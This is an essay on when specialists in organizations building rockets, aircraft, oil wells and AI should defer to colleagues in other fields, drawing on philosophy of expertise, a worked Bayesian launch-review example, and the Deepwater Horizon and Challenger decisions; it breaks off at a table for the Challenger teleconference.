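# Deference between specialists in organizations that build risky technology

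## What it means to defer to a colleague in another field

Deference is believing or accepting something because a person who seems to know better says so, rather than on one's own assessment. Patients defer to doctors, for instance. In organizations that build rockets, aircraft, oil wells or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), specialists routinely defer to one another. For example, the engineer who writes a rocket's flight software relies on a colleague's judgment that the fuel tank will hold.

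Philosophers have mostly written about deference as a problem for laypeople deciding whom to believe about vaccines or the climate. A specialist working with colleagues from other fields is a layperson about most of the project but the expert on one piece of it, which everybody else relies on. Deferring may be the only sensible choice for that specialist, or it may leave undone a job that nobody else can do.

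### Why nobody can check all of the work

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gives an extreme example from particle physics, a short paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. A group of 40 physicists and technicians then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the results. Many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machine. Hardwig concluded that it is often rational to believe a colleague without seeing the evidence.

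Time and numbers are only part of the difficulty, because even a test that looks simple can depend on expert judgment. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) examines how the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certifies new airliners. In one test, engineers run an engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The birds have to hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, and experts can disagree about where that is. On most modern engines it is the front edge of a fan blade, but on some designs it may be the root of the blade or the tip of its trailing edge.

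The speed of the birds is also disputed. The FAA uses 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft at takeoff and landing. Critics wanted 250, the aircraft speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA answered that a faster bird would make the test less severe, because at 200 knots the blade takes the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The Airline Pilots Association doubted that anyone had proved this. Settling such questions takes systems engineers, materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists, even though the questions concern only one test of one part of the aircraft.

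No regulator can follow all the work on a complex aircraft system from outside. In 1989, an internal review at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, because its own staff did not know the system well enough to help set the tests or verify the results. The work went to engineers whom the manufacturer employs and the FAA deputizes. There were about three of these engineers for every member of the FAA's certification staff in 1980, and eleven by 1992. Downer thinks more money would not have solved the problem, because judging such a system takes a familiarity that comes only from working on it. The FAA therefore assesses the people who build aeroplanes instead of the aeroplanes themselves.

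Software companies divide knowledge in much the same way. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) describes a developer who knows that one component keeps users' data for 72 hours after they have asked for its deletion. Other people in the company know who the users are and what the law requires, but nobody knows all of this. Companies cope by assigning credibility according to role. They believe developers about code, product managers about customers and compliance officers about regulation. Gogoll considers this broadly rational, because nobody has time to evaluate every claim, but finds that it works badly for an observation that spans two roles.

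Some of this reliance is unavoidable and some is a choice. *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014) calls a scientist's dependence on a colleague opaque if she lacks the expertise to carry out or properly assess the colleague's part of the work, and translucent if she has that expertise but relies on the colleague anyway. Many cases lie in between. A software engineer cannot judge a weld, but might well understand a table of loads if someone spent an hour explaining it.

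### A launch review

Four specialists at a hypothetical company meet to review a new rocket two days before its launch. One is responsible for structures, meaning the tanks, brackets and other parts that bear loads, and another for the flight software. A human-factors specialist studies how people read displays and act under pressure. The operations lead runs the crew that fuels the rocket and conducts the countdown. Each says "go" or "no go" to a manager, who decides whether to launch.

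A structures engineer reports that a replacement bracket will carry its load with plenty to spare. A second structures engineer has repeated the calculation, and technicians have pulled two brackets from the same batch until they broke, at loads far above any they would meet in flight. The software engineer has no opinion about brackets. If she insisted on forming one before saying "go", she would probably spend a week reaching a worse answer than the one she already has, while her own code went unread. She is plainly right to defer, and nobody was counting on her to check the bracket.

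Then the meeting turns to a helium tank whose pressure dropped a little overnight. The structures engineer blames the cold, because gas loses pressure as it cools and the drop is within the range he calculated. The operations lead had suspected a slow leak, because a week earlier her crew had to retighten a fitting on the line that fills the tank. The engineer has never heard about the fitting. But he knows tanks far better than she does, and twice before she has reported a leak when the cold was the cause. She decides he is probably right, says "go" and does not mention the fitting.

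The fitting is leaking.

### Full deference and weighing

A person's own assessment is what they would conclude before taking colleagues' opinions into account. The operations lead's own assessment was that the tank had a leak. After she listened to the structures engineer, her overall belief was that it did not. She could have reached that belief in either of two ways.

Full deference, which philosophers call preemption, means replacing one's own judgement with the specialist's. In *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the debate, Worsnip calls it the "strong view" and names Michael Huemer, Linda Zagzebski and Thomas Grundmann among its defenders. Zagzebski took the underlying idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who described reasons that replace a person's other reasons instead of adding to them. On this view, once the structures engineer has given a judgement, the fitting should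 have no effect on what the operations lead believes about the tank.

Weighing means treating the specialist's judgement as strong evidence and combining it with one's own. Suppose the operations lead had put the chance of a leak at one in two, and the structures engineer puts it at one in fifty. If she defers fully, she now believes one in fifty. If she weighs, she might end up at one in ten, because he has mostly persuaded her but the fitting still raises her estimate. On the bracket, the two methods would have given the software engineer the same answer, because she had no judgement of her own to combine with the specialist's. The methods give different answers when the non-specialist holds a fact that the specialist lacks.

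Almost everyone agrees that a real expert's word deserves a good deal of weight, but people still disagree about whether it should count as more than strong evidence. Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, raised a new problem for the view that an authority's testimony provides a different kind of reason for belief than other people's testimony, which provides only evidence.

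Deference can also be defined formally in terms of decisions, which makes the definition suitable for organizations. *Deference done better* defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision with that person's opinions instead of one's own. By this standard, the manager defers to the structures engineer about the tank if, for every decision that depends on whether it will leak, the manager would rather use the engineer's odds than a personal hunch. The paper's main concern is with modest experts, who are not certain that they deserve deference, such as an engineer who adds that his model of cold tanks has been wrong before. The most popular formal principles of deference become inconsistent when applied to such people, and the usual repair is also flawed because it permits deferring to someone whom one regards as an anti-expert.

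### Believing a colleague and going along with a decision

People also go along with decisions they think are wrong. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, an older guide for staff, gives a team member three choices when a decision is made: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and submit a formal Dissenting Opinion. The formal dissent is for issues important enough that the next level of management should review them. NASA also asks people to raise concerns while the team is still deliberating, so that whoever decides has heard them.

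Someone who disagrees with a decision but supports it anyway has complied without deferring in belief. They keep their own judgement, and if they have put it on record, anyone who reopens the question can find it. The operations lead, by contrast, had sincerely changed her mind by the end of the meeting. Even a well-run procedure for dissent doesn't help in such a case, because the person has no objection left to record.

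In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén adapts a distinction between belief and acceptance from the philosopher Jonathan Cohen. Believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means having a policy of treating it as given in a particular setting. A person can honestly do one without the other. A doctor who gives a second opinion may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if, all things considered, she leans towards believing her colleague. Courts similarly tell jurors to disregard hearsay in reaching a verdict, however it has affected their private beliefs.

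The operations lead could have done the same. She could honestly have said, "He's probably right about the cold, but going by what my crew saw, I'd have said a leak." The manager would then have heard both her own assessment and her overall belief, and known which was which, and the structures engineer would have learned about the fitting.

### Who counts as the one who knows better

Full deference and weighing both require a way to tell who the expert is. Worsnip separates two conceptions of an expert. On the status conception, an expert is anyone the public recognizes as an authority on the subject, which inside a company is roughly the person with the job title. On the reliability conception, an expert is someone with a record of being right about the subject.

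Recognized status is easy to see, but deferring to everyone who has it is a bad rule. People in recognized positions can be misinformed or shade their conclusions towards their interests, and a few lie. Deferring to reliable people is a much sounder rule, but it is much harder to follow. Checking someone's record requires a separate way of knowing which of their answers were correct, and anyone who has one has little need of the expert. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating recognized experts as reliable unless there are strong positive reasons to think they aren't.

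Colleagues can judge a specialist's reliability better than the public can, because they watch one another work for years and tests sometimes show who was right, such as whether brackets broke where the structures engineer said they would. But the record is thinnest where it would be most useful. A new rocket has flown only a few times, if at all, so a designer whose work has a flaw that destroys one rocket in a hundred will usually have no failures on record.

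The FAA has the same difficulty in choosing its designated engineers. It reviews their qualifications, work experience and job performance, a mixture of status and record. One engineer told Downer that no outside body could assess how well a team understands something like fly-by-wire (computer control of an aircraft), and that peers are the best judges of who is competent and who merely talks well. He may be right, but relying on peers is uncomfortable because they often have the same employer and training as the engineers they judge.

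### Internal checks

An internal check is a point inside an organization where someone is expected to catch an error before it does harm. The repeated calculation and the pull test were internal checks on the bracket. The operations lead's "go" was a check on everything that had happened to the rocket on the ground. When the manager heard it, it was natural to infer that nothing in the fuelling crew's experience pointed to a leak. In fact, the operations lead was repeating the structures engineer's opinion, which the manager had already heard.

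She may have been reasonable to believe him, since he was the better judge of tanks and her own record on leaks was poor. Dellsén grants that an expert who blindly trusts an equally good colleague is at least as likely to be right as one who works the question out alone. But Dellsén argues that independent thinking is valuable to the group, because agreement among experts who have each made up their own minds is, other things being equal, better evidence for the people who have to rely on it. That argument concerns experts within a single field. Losing independent judgment can be worse in a review that spans several fields, since each specialist may be the only person in the room who knows some relevant fact.

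Even when it is reasonable for one person to believe what a colleague says, deferring may harm a group that needs several separate judgements. Philosophers disagree about whether this harm gives an individual any reason not to defer. Worsnip points out that some harms, such as the loss of robust debate, appear only when many people defer, so one person's choice may make no difference. He also describes a slower harm, in which people who always defer never develop the judgement they would need to think for themselves.

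The point about numbers concerns whole societies and is much weaker for a group of five. The operations lead was one of four reviewers and the only one covering the fill line. The manager needed to hear from her about the fitting, and she could report it without resisting the structures engineer's view or thinking herself his equal on tanks.

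## When deferring to a specialist is the reasonable thing to do

The standard philosophical argument for deference applies to both the software engineer and the operations lead, but it is much stronger for the software engineer. She had no opinion of her own about the bracket, so she gave up nothing by accepting a colleague's word at the launch review, whereas the operations lead had an opinion about the tank and a fact to support it.

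### Relying on evidence one has never seen

Hardwig built his argument around two people: A, who has studied a question, and B, who has not. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A has good evidence for a claim, because A has carried out a long and systematic inquiry.
2. B has not done that inquiry and may lack the training to do it. B may not even be able to follow A's evidence.
3. B has good reasons to think that A did the inquiry and so has good reasons for the claim.
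4. Good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for a claim are themselves good reasons to believe the claim.
5. Where a question takes sustained inquiry to answer, a person who has done the inquiry is less likely to be wrong than a person who has not.

B can therefore rationally believe the claim without seeing the evidence for it. If B would probably get a worse answer by working the question out alone, it is less rational to insist on doing so. Hardwig applies this even to a patient whose doctors disagree. He writes in a footnote that the patient should not make his own diagnosis, whether or not he has read up on the illness.

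Premise 4 looks the most doubtful. Hardwig argues that if it were false, most of what people in a complex society believe would be irrational, because it rests on somebody else's inquiry, and people would become less rational as their society learned more, which is hard to accept. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, extends the point to experts, who also depend on authority, especially when a claim crosses from one field into another. He considers it presumptively rational to defer to authorities, but warns that doing so tends to close off debate.

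Inside an organization, premise 3 needs more care. B has evidence about A but not about the tank. B can ask C whether A is any good, but then B is relying on C. Hardwig says such a chain is sound only if it ends with somebody who has the evidence. A manager who hears "go" from four people has good grounds for confidence if one of them examined the tank, but very poor grounds if each assumed that another had.

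Hardwig also allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or has given in to pressure from them. He thinks such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument regardless of the motives behind it. A layperson may also raise objections, provided that she lets the expert judge them. So even on Hardwig's view, the operations lead could have mentioned the fitting, and the structures engineer would have had to deal with it.

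Later philosophers have corrected one part of Hardwig's argument. He held that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence only that the expert knows what he is talking about, and not evidence for the expert's claim. Worsnip thinks this depends on too narrow a notion of evidence, since a reliable person's word is, in a perfectly good sense, evidence for what they say. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, likewise keeps Hardwig's view that laypeople depend on experts but drops his claim that they have no evidence. This matters because evidence can normally be combined with other evidence, though defenders of full deference think a specialist's word is an exception.

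### The case for setting one's own judgement aside

The best-known argument for full deference is about track records. Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that Zagzebski took it from Raz, and then argues against it. Suppose a man knows an authority is right more often than he is about a certain kind of question. He makes up his own mind each time, then gives the authority's view some extra weight. He makes mistakes at the authority's rate when he ends up siding with the authority, but at his own, higher rate when he keeps his own view. He can match the authority's record only by deferring every time.

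Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and subjects predict the next flash. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, so they are right about 63% of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time.

Worsnip reports that Michael Huemer thinks ordinary people should not even try to evaluate the evidence on disputed public questions, and should suspend judgement where the experts disagree. If the experts have failed to settle a question, an amateur is unlikely to do better. There is also a more practical argument for deference. An ideal reasoner could give her own assessment a little weight beside the expert's. But people overrate their own judgement, so in practice they may give it too much weight, and they lose almost nothing by giving it none.

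Thomas Grundmann makes a different argument that is more useful for organizations. In *Preemptive Authority*, he describes a man who sees widgets that look red, then learns from a trustworthy colleague that they are under red light. The widgets might still be red, but the man can no longer use their appearance as a reason to think so. Grundmann argues that once a layperson knows an expert's verdict, they likewise can no longer rely on their own reasons. In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann explain that a layperson who learns what the expert believes typically gains reason to think that the expert has already evaluated the layperson's evidence, and has done it better, so adding that evidence again would be a kind of double counting.

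This argument is convincing when the expert has the layperson's evidence, as Grundmann says experts typically do. The structures engineer lacked that evidence, having never heard about the fitting.

### Four thousand pills an hour

Lackey's main objection concerns experts who say something absurd. Zagzebski herself had raised the case of a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. If the physician's judgement replaces all the patient's other reasons, the patient seems to have no way to notice that the advice is mad.

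Zagzebski replies that the patient will trust his belief about the pills more than his belief that the physician is a good guide to his health, so he will stop regarding her as an authority and no longer have to defer. Lackey objects that if people decide whether someone is still an expert by comparing what she says with everything else they know, they are weighing her word against other evidence. Lackey also objects that many people never lose faith. Members of a cult may accept a leader's outrageous claims because everybody around them does, and Zagzebski's view makes that rational for as long as they trust him.

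Grundmann gives up Zagzebski's reply and argues instead that an expert's word displaces only reasons that belong to the expert's own field. The patient can't use his amateur pharmacology against the physician, but he can still use arithmetic to work out that 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second. Grundmann also points out that some true claims seem absurd. If someone tied a rope tightly around the equator and then lengthened it by 12 metres, the rope would stand about 1.9 metres clear of the ground all the way round. Most people would guess that the gap was close to zero. A layperson who rejected every expert claim that struck him as obviously false would therefore reject some true ones.

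In his reply, Grundmann narrows full deference so that the pills example no longer counts against it. But the operations lead doubted the tank because of something her crew had done to a fitting, and Grundmann's rule doesn't make clear whether that reason belongs to the structures engineer's field or to hers. Much of what colleagues know about one another's work is similarly hard to classify.

Lackey also disputes the argument from track records. A person who treats the expert's word as evidence that always outweighs their other reasons will have the same record as a person who defers fully, so the record is no argument for discarding those reasons. Following the expert except when one knows she is wrong would produce a better record than either. Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers, who give reasons and answer questions. She describes an oncologist who was away when a patient's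 scans came back. A competent colleague reads them and briefly tells her that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. The oncologist may then know what is wrong with the patient, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't just announce it to him as his specialist, because she couldn't answer any questions about it. A reviewer who says "go" on somebody else's word is in much the same position.

### A specialist who is right 95% of the time

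Suppose a company tests 2,000 tanks over the years, and half of them are sound. The structures engineer judges each tank correctly 95% of the time, whether it is sound or not. The operations lead is right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, so when he misjudges a tank, she is no more or less likely to misjudge it too.

The engineer will call 1,000 of the tanks safe. They divide up like this:

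| | Sound | Unsound | Chance that the tank is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer says safe | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Engineer says safe, operations lead agrees | 665 | 15 | about 98% |
| Engineer says safe, operations lead disagrees | 285 | 35 | about 89% |

The same figures come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the strength of each piece of evidence. The engineer's "safe" multiplies the odds by 95/5, or 19. The operations lead's "unsafe" multiplies them by 30/70. The odds are then about 8 to 1 in favor of "safe", or 89%. If she says "safe" instead, her factor is 70/30 and the odds rise to about 44 to 1, or 98%.

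Now suppose the company launches only if the tank has at least a 93% chance of being sound. A manager who defers fully to the engineer puts the chance at 95% whatever the operations lead says, and launches. A manager who weighs both opinions puts it at 89% when they conflict, and holds the launch because of the operations lead, who is the weaker judge.

She has done so even though the engineer is still very probably right, with an 89% chance that the tank is sound. If the manager's only task were to say whether the tank was sound, weighing and full deference would produce the same answer every time. The argument from track records seems so strong because it is based on counting right and wrong answers, and by that count nobody in this example can improve on the engineer. But a launch decision depends on how likely the bad outcome is, and a threshold of 93% makes sense if launching with an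 unsound tank is about 13 times as bad as holding a launch needlessly. Among the tanks that the engineer passes, a manager who defers fully launches with 50 unsound ones, which is as bad as 650 needless holds. A manager who weighs launches with 15 unsound ones and holds 285 sound ones, which is as bad as 480 needless holds.

Weighing also makes use of agreement, which raised the chance from 95% to 98%. Under a strict version of full deference, the operations lead's support should count for nothing. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) singles out cases like this, where the layperson and the authority already agree, as especially awkward for Zagzebski. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz go further in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, arguing formally that full deference is mistaken under reasonable assumptions about reliability.

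The non-specialist does not have to be very accurate for an objection to matter. With these numbers, anyone who is right more than about 59% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the engineer's, can bring the chance below 93% by objecting. The engineer's accuracy matters much more. If he were right 99% of the time, the chance would still be almost 98% after the operations lead objected, and the manager should launch.

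This result depends heavily on the operations lead having independent information. Suppose she has none and is only reading the engineer's charts, less well than he does. She might then object to 30% of the tanks he passes whether they are sound or not, which would be 285 of the 950 sound ones and 15 of the 50 unsound ones. Of those 300 tanks, 95% are sound, so her objection gives the manager no reason to change his earlier estimate of 95%. Constantin and Grundmann have this situation in mind, and they are right that her opinion should make no difference here. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A non-specialist's doubt deserves weight to the extent that it reflects something the specialist has not already taken into account.

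She also has to know roughly how often she is right, and people tend to be poor judges of that. An operations lead who thinks she is right 70% of the time but is right only half the time will cause many needless holds. Worsnip suggests that full deference is most plausible where someone is outright incompetent to assess the evidence, such as a person looking at raw climate data without the training to interpret it. Below some level of competence, a person's own judgement only adds noise.

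### More information or better reasoning

A specialist can be the better judge because they have more information or because they are better at working out what the information shows. The philosopher Ned Hall calls the first kind a "database expert" and the second an "analyst expert". A technician who has watched a particular pump for ten years may be a database expert about it. A statistician who has never seen the pump, but can tell whether its failures form a pattern, is an analyst expert. Most specialists are some of each, and Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, includes both in his definition of an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions.

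It makes sense to defer fully to a database expert only if she knows everything relevant that the person deferring knows. Otherwise he has something to add, even if it is small. The gap is easier to close with an analyst expert, because the non-specialist can supply the missing fact and let the expert work out what it means. Adam Elga has described this kind of deference as adopting the opinion the expert would hold if she also had one's own extra information. The operations lead should have asked herself what the structures engineer would think about the tank once he knew about the fitting, rather than what he already thought, and the easiest way to find out was to tell him.

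Telling the engineer about the fitting would often settle the matter better than any weighting of opinions. If he understands the other specialist's evidence and still blames the cold, his second opinion takes that evidence into account, and she has much less reason to reject his verdict.

### Choosing whom to defer to

All of this assumes that people can tell who the specialist is and how good they are. Goldman asks how a novice could justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other, and identifies five kinds of evidence the novice could use: each expert's arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

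He is cautious about judging experts by their arguments. A novice usually cannot judge an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps failing to reply. That is some sign of who knows more, but it is easy to fake, since a well-coached witness can sound quick and sure. Agreement among experts adds little to the first opinion if they copy one another, as a later section explains.

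As an example of how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias is harder to detect when a whole field shares it, because a second opinion from within the field will have the same slant.

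Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen object, as Worsnip notes, that only someone who already knows the answers can check a record. Goldman's answer is that some questions are hard to answer beforehand but easy afterwards. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how to fix an air conditioner can tell whether it blows cold air after the repair.

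Goldman's answer works for eclipses and air conditioners, where everyone can eventually see whether the specialist was right. It works much less well for rare failures, because a danger that a specialist wrongly dismisses will usually not appear, and each time it doesn't, his colleagues will trust him more. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is more sceptical than any of these writers. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts suffer from much the same biases. This can hardly apply to a load calculation that a pull test confirms the next day, but it is a fair warning about interpreting a reading that nobody has seen before.

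Goldman was writing about strangers, such as jurors listening to expert witnesses. Colleagues know one another's records and who admits mistakes, and they can ask for an explanation and come back the next day with another question. But a company usually has only one specialist, or a small team, on a given part, so there may be no rival to expose a bad argument. Colleagues also work to the same deadline. A juror can at least hear from a witness paid by the other side, but if a delay would hurt the whole company, a reviewer will struggle to find any colleague with no interest in the answer.

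### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. A few hours earlier, the people on the rig had run a test that showed the well was leaking, but they decided that the well had passed. The fullest account of the test comes from the chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up to investigate.

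The Deepwater Horizon crew was preparing to leave the well for another rig to finish. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out, and only one of the three pressure tests that day, the negative pressure test, could check it. For this test, the crew replaces some of the heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater so that the pressure inside the well falls below the pressure outside. They open a pipe at the top until its pressure drops to zero, then close it and watch the pressure. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero. A federal court found in 2014 that people in the industry easily understand this standard, according to the law firm Morrow & Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II*.

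During a pressure test of the Macondo well, the pressure in the drill pipe kept coming back. After three attempts to release it, it rose to 1,262, 773 and 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi), respectively. BP had two well site leaders on the rig, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, who were changing shifts. By industry practice, they decided whether the test had passed. The drilling crew worked for Transocean, which owned the rig. Jason Anderson, a toolpusher (the supervisor of a drilling crew), told the two men that a "bladder effect" caused the 1,400 psi reading. He said heavy mud in the pipe above the well was pressing on a rubber seal, which passed the pressure on to the well below. "Bob and Don, this happens all the time," he said. The driller, Dewey Revette, agreed that he had seen it before.

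Vidrine was not entirely satisfied and insisted on a second test using another pipe, the kill line. Both pipes led into the same space, so their pressures should have matched, but for 30 minutes the kill line stayed at zero while the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. Something was probably blocking the kill line. Vidrine kept talking about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny. He eventually accepted the zero reading, and the crew removed the mud that had been holding back the oil and gas.

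Every industry expert the commission's investigators consulted said the bladder effect does not exist. Even if it did, the pressure would have disappeared once the crew bled the pipes. But the record of the conversation is one-sided, because it comes from a BP trainee's testimony and BP's notes of interviews with Kaluza and Vidrine. Anderson and Revette died in the explosion. Transocean disputes the BP accounts, although those accounts agree with one another and the investigators found nothing that contradicted them.

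The explanation does uncomfortably well on Goldman's five kinds of evidence. The crew was highly experienced, according to the commission's investigators, which covers credentials. A second man with long experience agreed. Anderson had no obvious motive to distort the truth, since he was standing on top of the well. "This happens all the time" sounds like a track record, and Kaluza took it as one. He later told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen the effect so many times, it must be real. His reasoning follows Hardwig's formula almost word for word, since he believed that Anderson had good reasons and on that basis believed what Anderson said.

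Most of these passes are weak. Transocean did not train its crews to interpret negative pressure tests, and its well control handbook did not describe one, so Anderson's credentials in drilling did not necessarily cover this question. Revette came from the same crew. Having often seen a pressure rise is not a track record of explaining one correctly, and nobody in the room could point to an earlier well where someone had blamed the bladder effect and later checks had proved him right. Anderson's honesty did not rule out bias either. The investigators thought that the people on the rig had assumed from the start that the cement was good, and had kept testing and explaining until they convinced themselves.

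The explanation's only clear failing was in its reasoning. It didn't account for why bleeding the pipe had not got rid of the pressure, or why two pipes into the same space read 0 and 1,400. Someone without Anderson's years on rigs could have asked about either. The trainee, Lee Lambert, asked about the effect that evening and accepted the answer, but after the blowout he agreed that it made no sense.

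Lackey's safeguard, that people can reject plainly absurd expert claims, would not have helped much either. Bartlit Beck, the chief counsel's law firm, calls the explanations that BP's men accepted "facially implausible" in *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*. But Kaluza found the effect plausible enough that he was still defending it a week after the blowout. How absurd a claim sounds depends on what the listener already knows, and neither of BP's well site leaders knew this test well.

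In Hall's terms, Anderson presented himself as a database expert, someone who had seen this many times. But the well site leaders already had the data, with both readings in front of them. They needed someone who could work out what the readings meant, and BP had engineers onshore who often answered such questions for the rig. The investigators found no evidence that anyone on the rig called these engineers about the test. John Guide, who led BP's wells team from Houston, later said he would have expected a call, given those pressures.

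Vidrine's unease would have been enough to justify stopping. In the tank example, an objection from a fairly unreliable judge was worth acting on because an accident was 13 times as bad as a needless hold. On the rig, acting on a doubt would have taken a telephone call and perhaps a few hours' delay, while ignoring it risked a blowout. Even a slight doubt was therefore a reason to stop if the crew's explanation had not answered it.

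One conversation with shore did take place, shortly before 9 p.m., about an hour before the rig exploded. Mark Hafle, a senior BP drilling engineer, called from Houston to see how the work was going. Vidrine told him that there had been a problem with the negative pressure test and that the team had resolved it. Hafle had the well's data on his screen and could have looked up the 1,400 psi himself, but there is no sign that the two men discussed the test any further. The US Chemical Safety Board's report, CSB (2016), uses the call as a case study in non-technical skills.

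## Where a specialist's authority ends: the Challenger launch decision

Jason Anderson knew a great deal about drilling, but the well site leaders on the Deepwater Horizon relied on his judgment about a pressure test, a slightly different subject. Colleagues easily stretch one another's authority in this way, because their subjects overlap and few people say where their own expertise ends. The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 depended on such a boundary. It is unusually well documented, because the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned the people who had argued the night before about whether to launch.

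### Fields, experts and trespassers

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) defines a field by its questions, so a field can be much narrower than a department or a degree. The question of how a rubber seal behaves near freezing could define a field. An expert in a field has enough evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence.

An epistemic trespasser is someone competent in one field who passes judgement in another where they lack competence. One of Ballantyne's examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne objects mainly to holding confident opinions on another field's questions, and less to investigating them. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They think outsiders with relevant skills and evidence are entitled to a view more often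 than most philosophers allow, provided they also know how and to whom to defer.

Ballantyne calls a question hybridized if answering it takes evidence from two or more fields, skills from two or more fields, or both. A hybrid judgement is an answer to a hybridized question. For example, the question of what killed the dinosaurs belongs to palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers, and any of them who answers it alone is probably trespassing on the others' fields.

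### Is it safe enough to fly?

Deciding whether a shuttle is safe enough to fly requires both an estimate of how likely a failure is and a decision about how much risk the flight is worth. In the earlier example of the tank, people who knew about tanks estimated an 89% chance that it was sound. The company required 93%, a threshold based on how bad an accident would be compared with a needless delay. Knowing about tanks does not help anyone make that comparison.

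Fileva makes a similar point in *What Do Experts Know?* about the epidemiologists who recommended lockdowns in 2020. They knew how a virus spreads, but a lockdown also puts people out of work and makes some isolated people seriously depressed, and somebody has to weigh those harms against the infections. Even if every epidemiologist agreed, their recommendation would still involve ranking values, which is outside their training. Likewise, an engineer who says "it isn't safe" has compared an estimate with some standard of acceptable risk, often without mentioning the standard.

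Engineers cannot always give managers a risk estimate and leave the decision to them, because engineers often have no number to give. They have a few tests and some worn parts from earlier flights, and it takes an engineer to explain how far such evidence can be trusted in new conditions. Managers know what a delay would cost, but the crew would suffer most in a disaster, and managers have no special insight into what the crew's lives are worth. So neither group has authority over the whole decision. Managers may decide that a one-in-ten risk is worth taking, but they clearly have no authority to change the estimate to one in a thousand.

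### How damage to the seals became acceptable

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in steel segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments. When the rocket ignited, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, and the second ring was a backup. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work.

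The Presidential Commission traced the problem to a 1977 test, in which pressure bent the joint open when the designers had expected it to close. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered much, but Marshall's engineers thought it was serious, and one of their 1979 memos called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". By 1986 the two sides had roughly swapped positions.

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings by 0.053 inches. The designers had never meant hot gas to reach the rings. A year later Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. NASA then waived its rule requiring a backup. Many people at both organizations still talked as if the second ring were a backup.

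More damage appeared in 1984. Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and laboratory tests showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Because of that margin of about 5%, NASA accepted that erosion would happen on some flights. In April 1985 a ring in another joint, at the rocket's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, but the second ring held. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by placing a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight that followed. The senior officials who approved launches told the commission that they had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

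Cold had become part of the discussion that January, after a launch with the rings at 53°F, the lowest temperature so far. Hot gas had blown past the first ring in two of the joints between segments, leaving soot. Thiokol reported to Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Its engineers then tested how well the rubber could stay in contact with the metal as a joint opened. A booster joint has to seal in under a second. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

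In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, warned in a memo that a failure like the one at the nozzle could happen in a joint between segments and kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the joint. One of its supporters soon wrote a report that began with the word "HELP!" and complained of delays. Meanwhile, managers at Thiokol and Marshall advised NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying.

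### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

| Person | Job |
|---|---|
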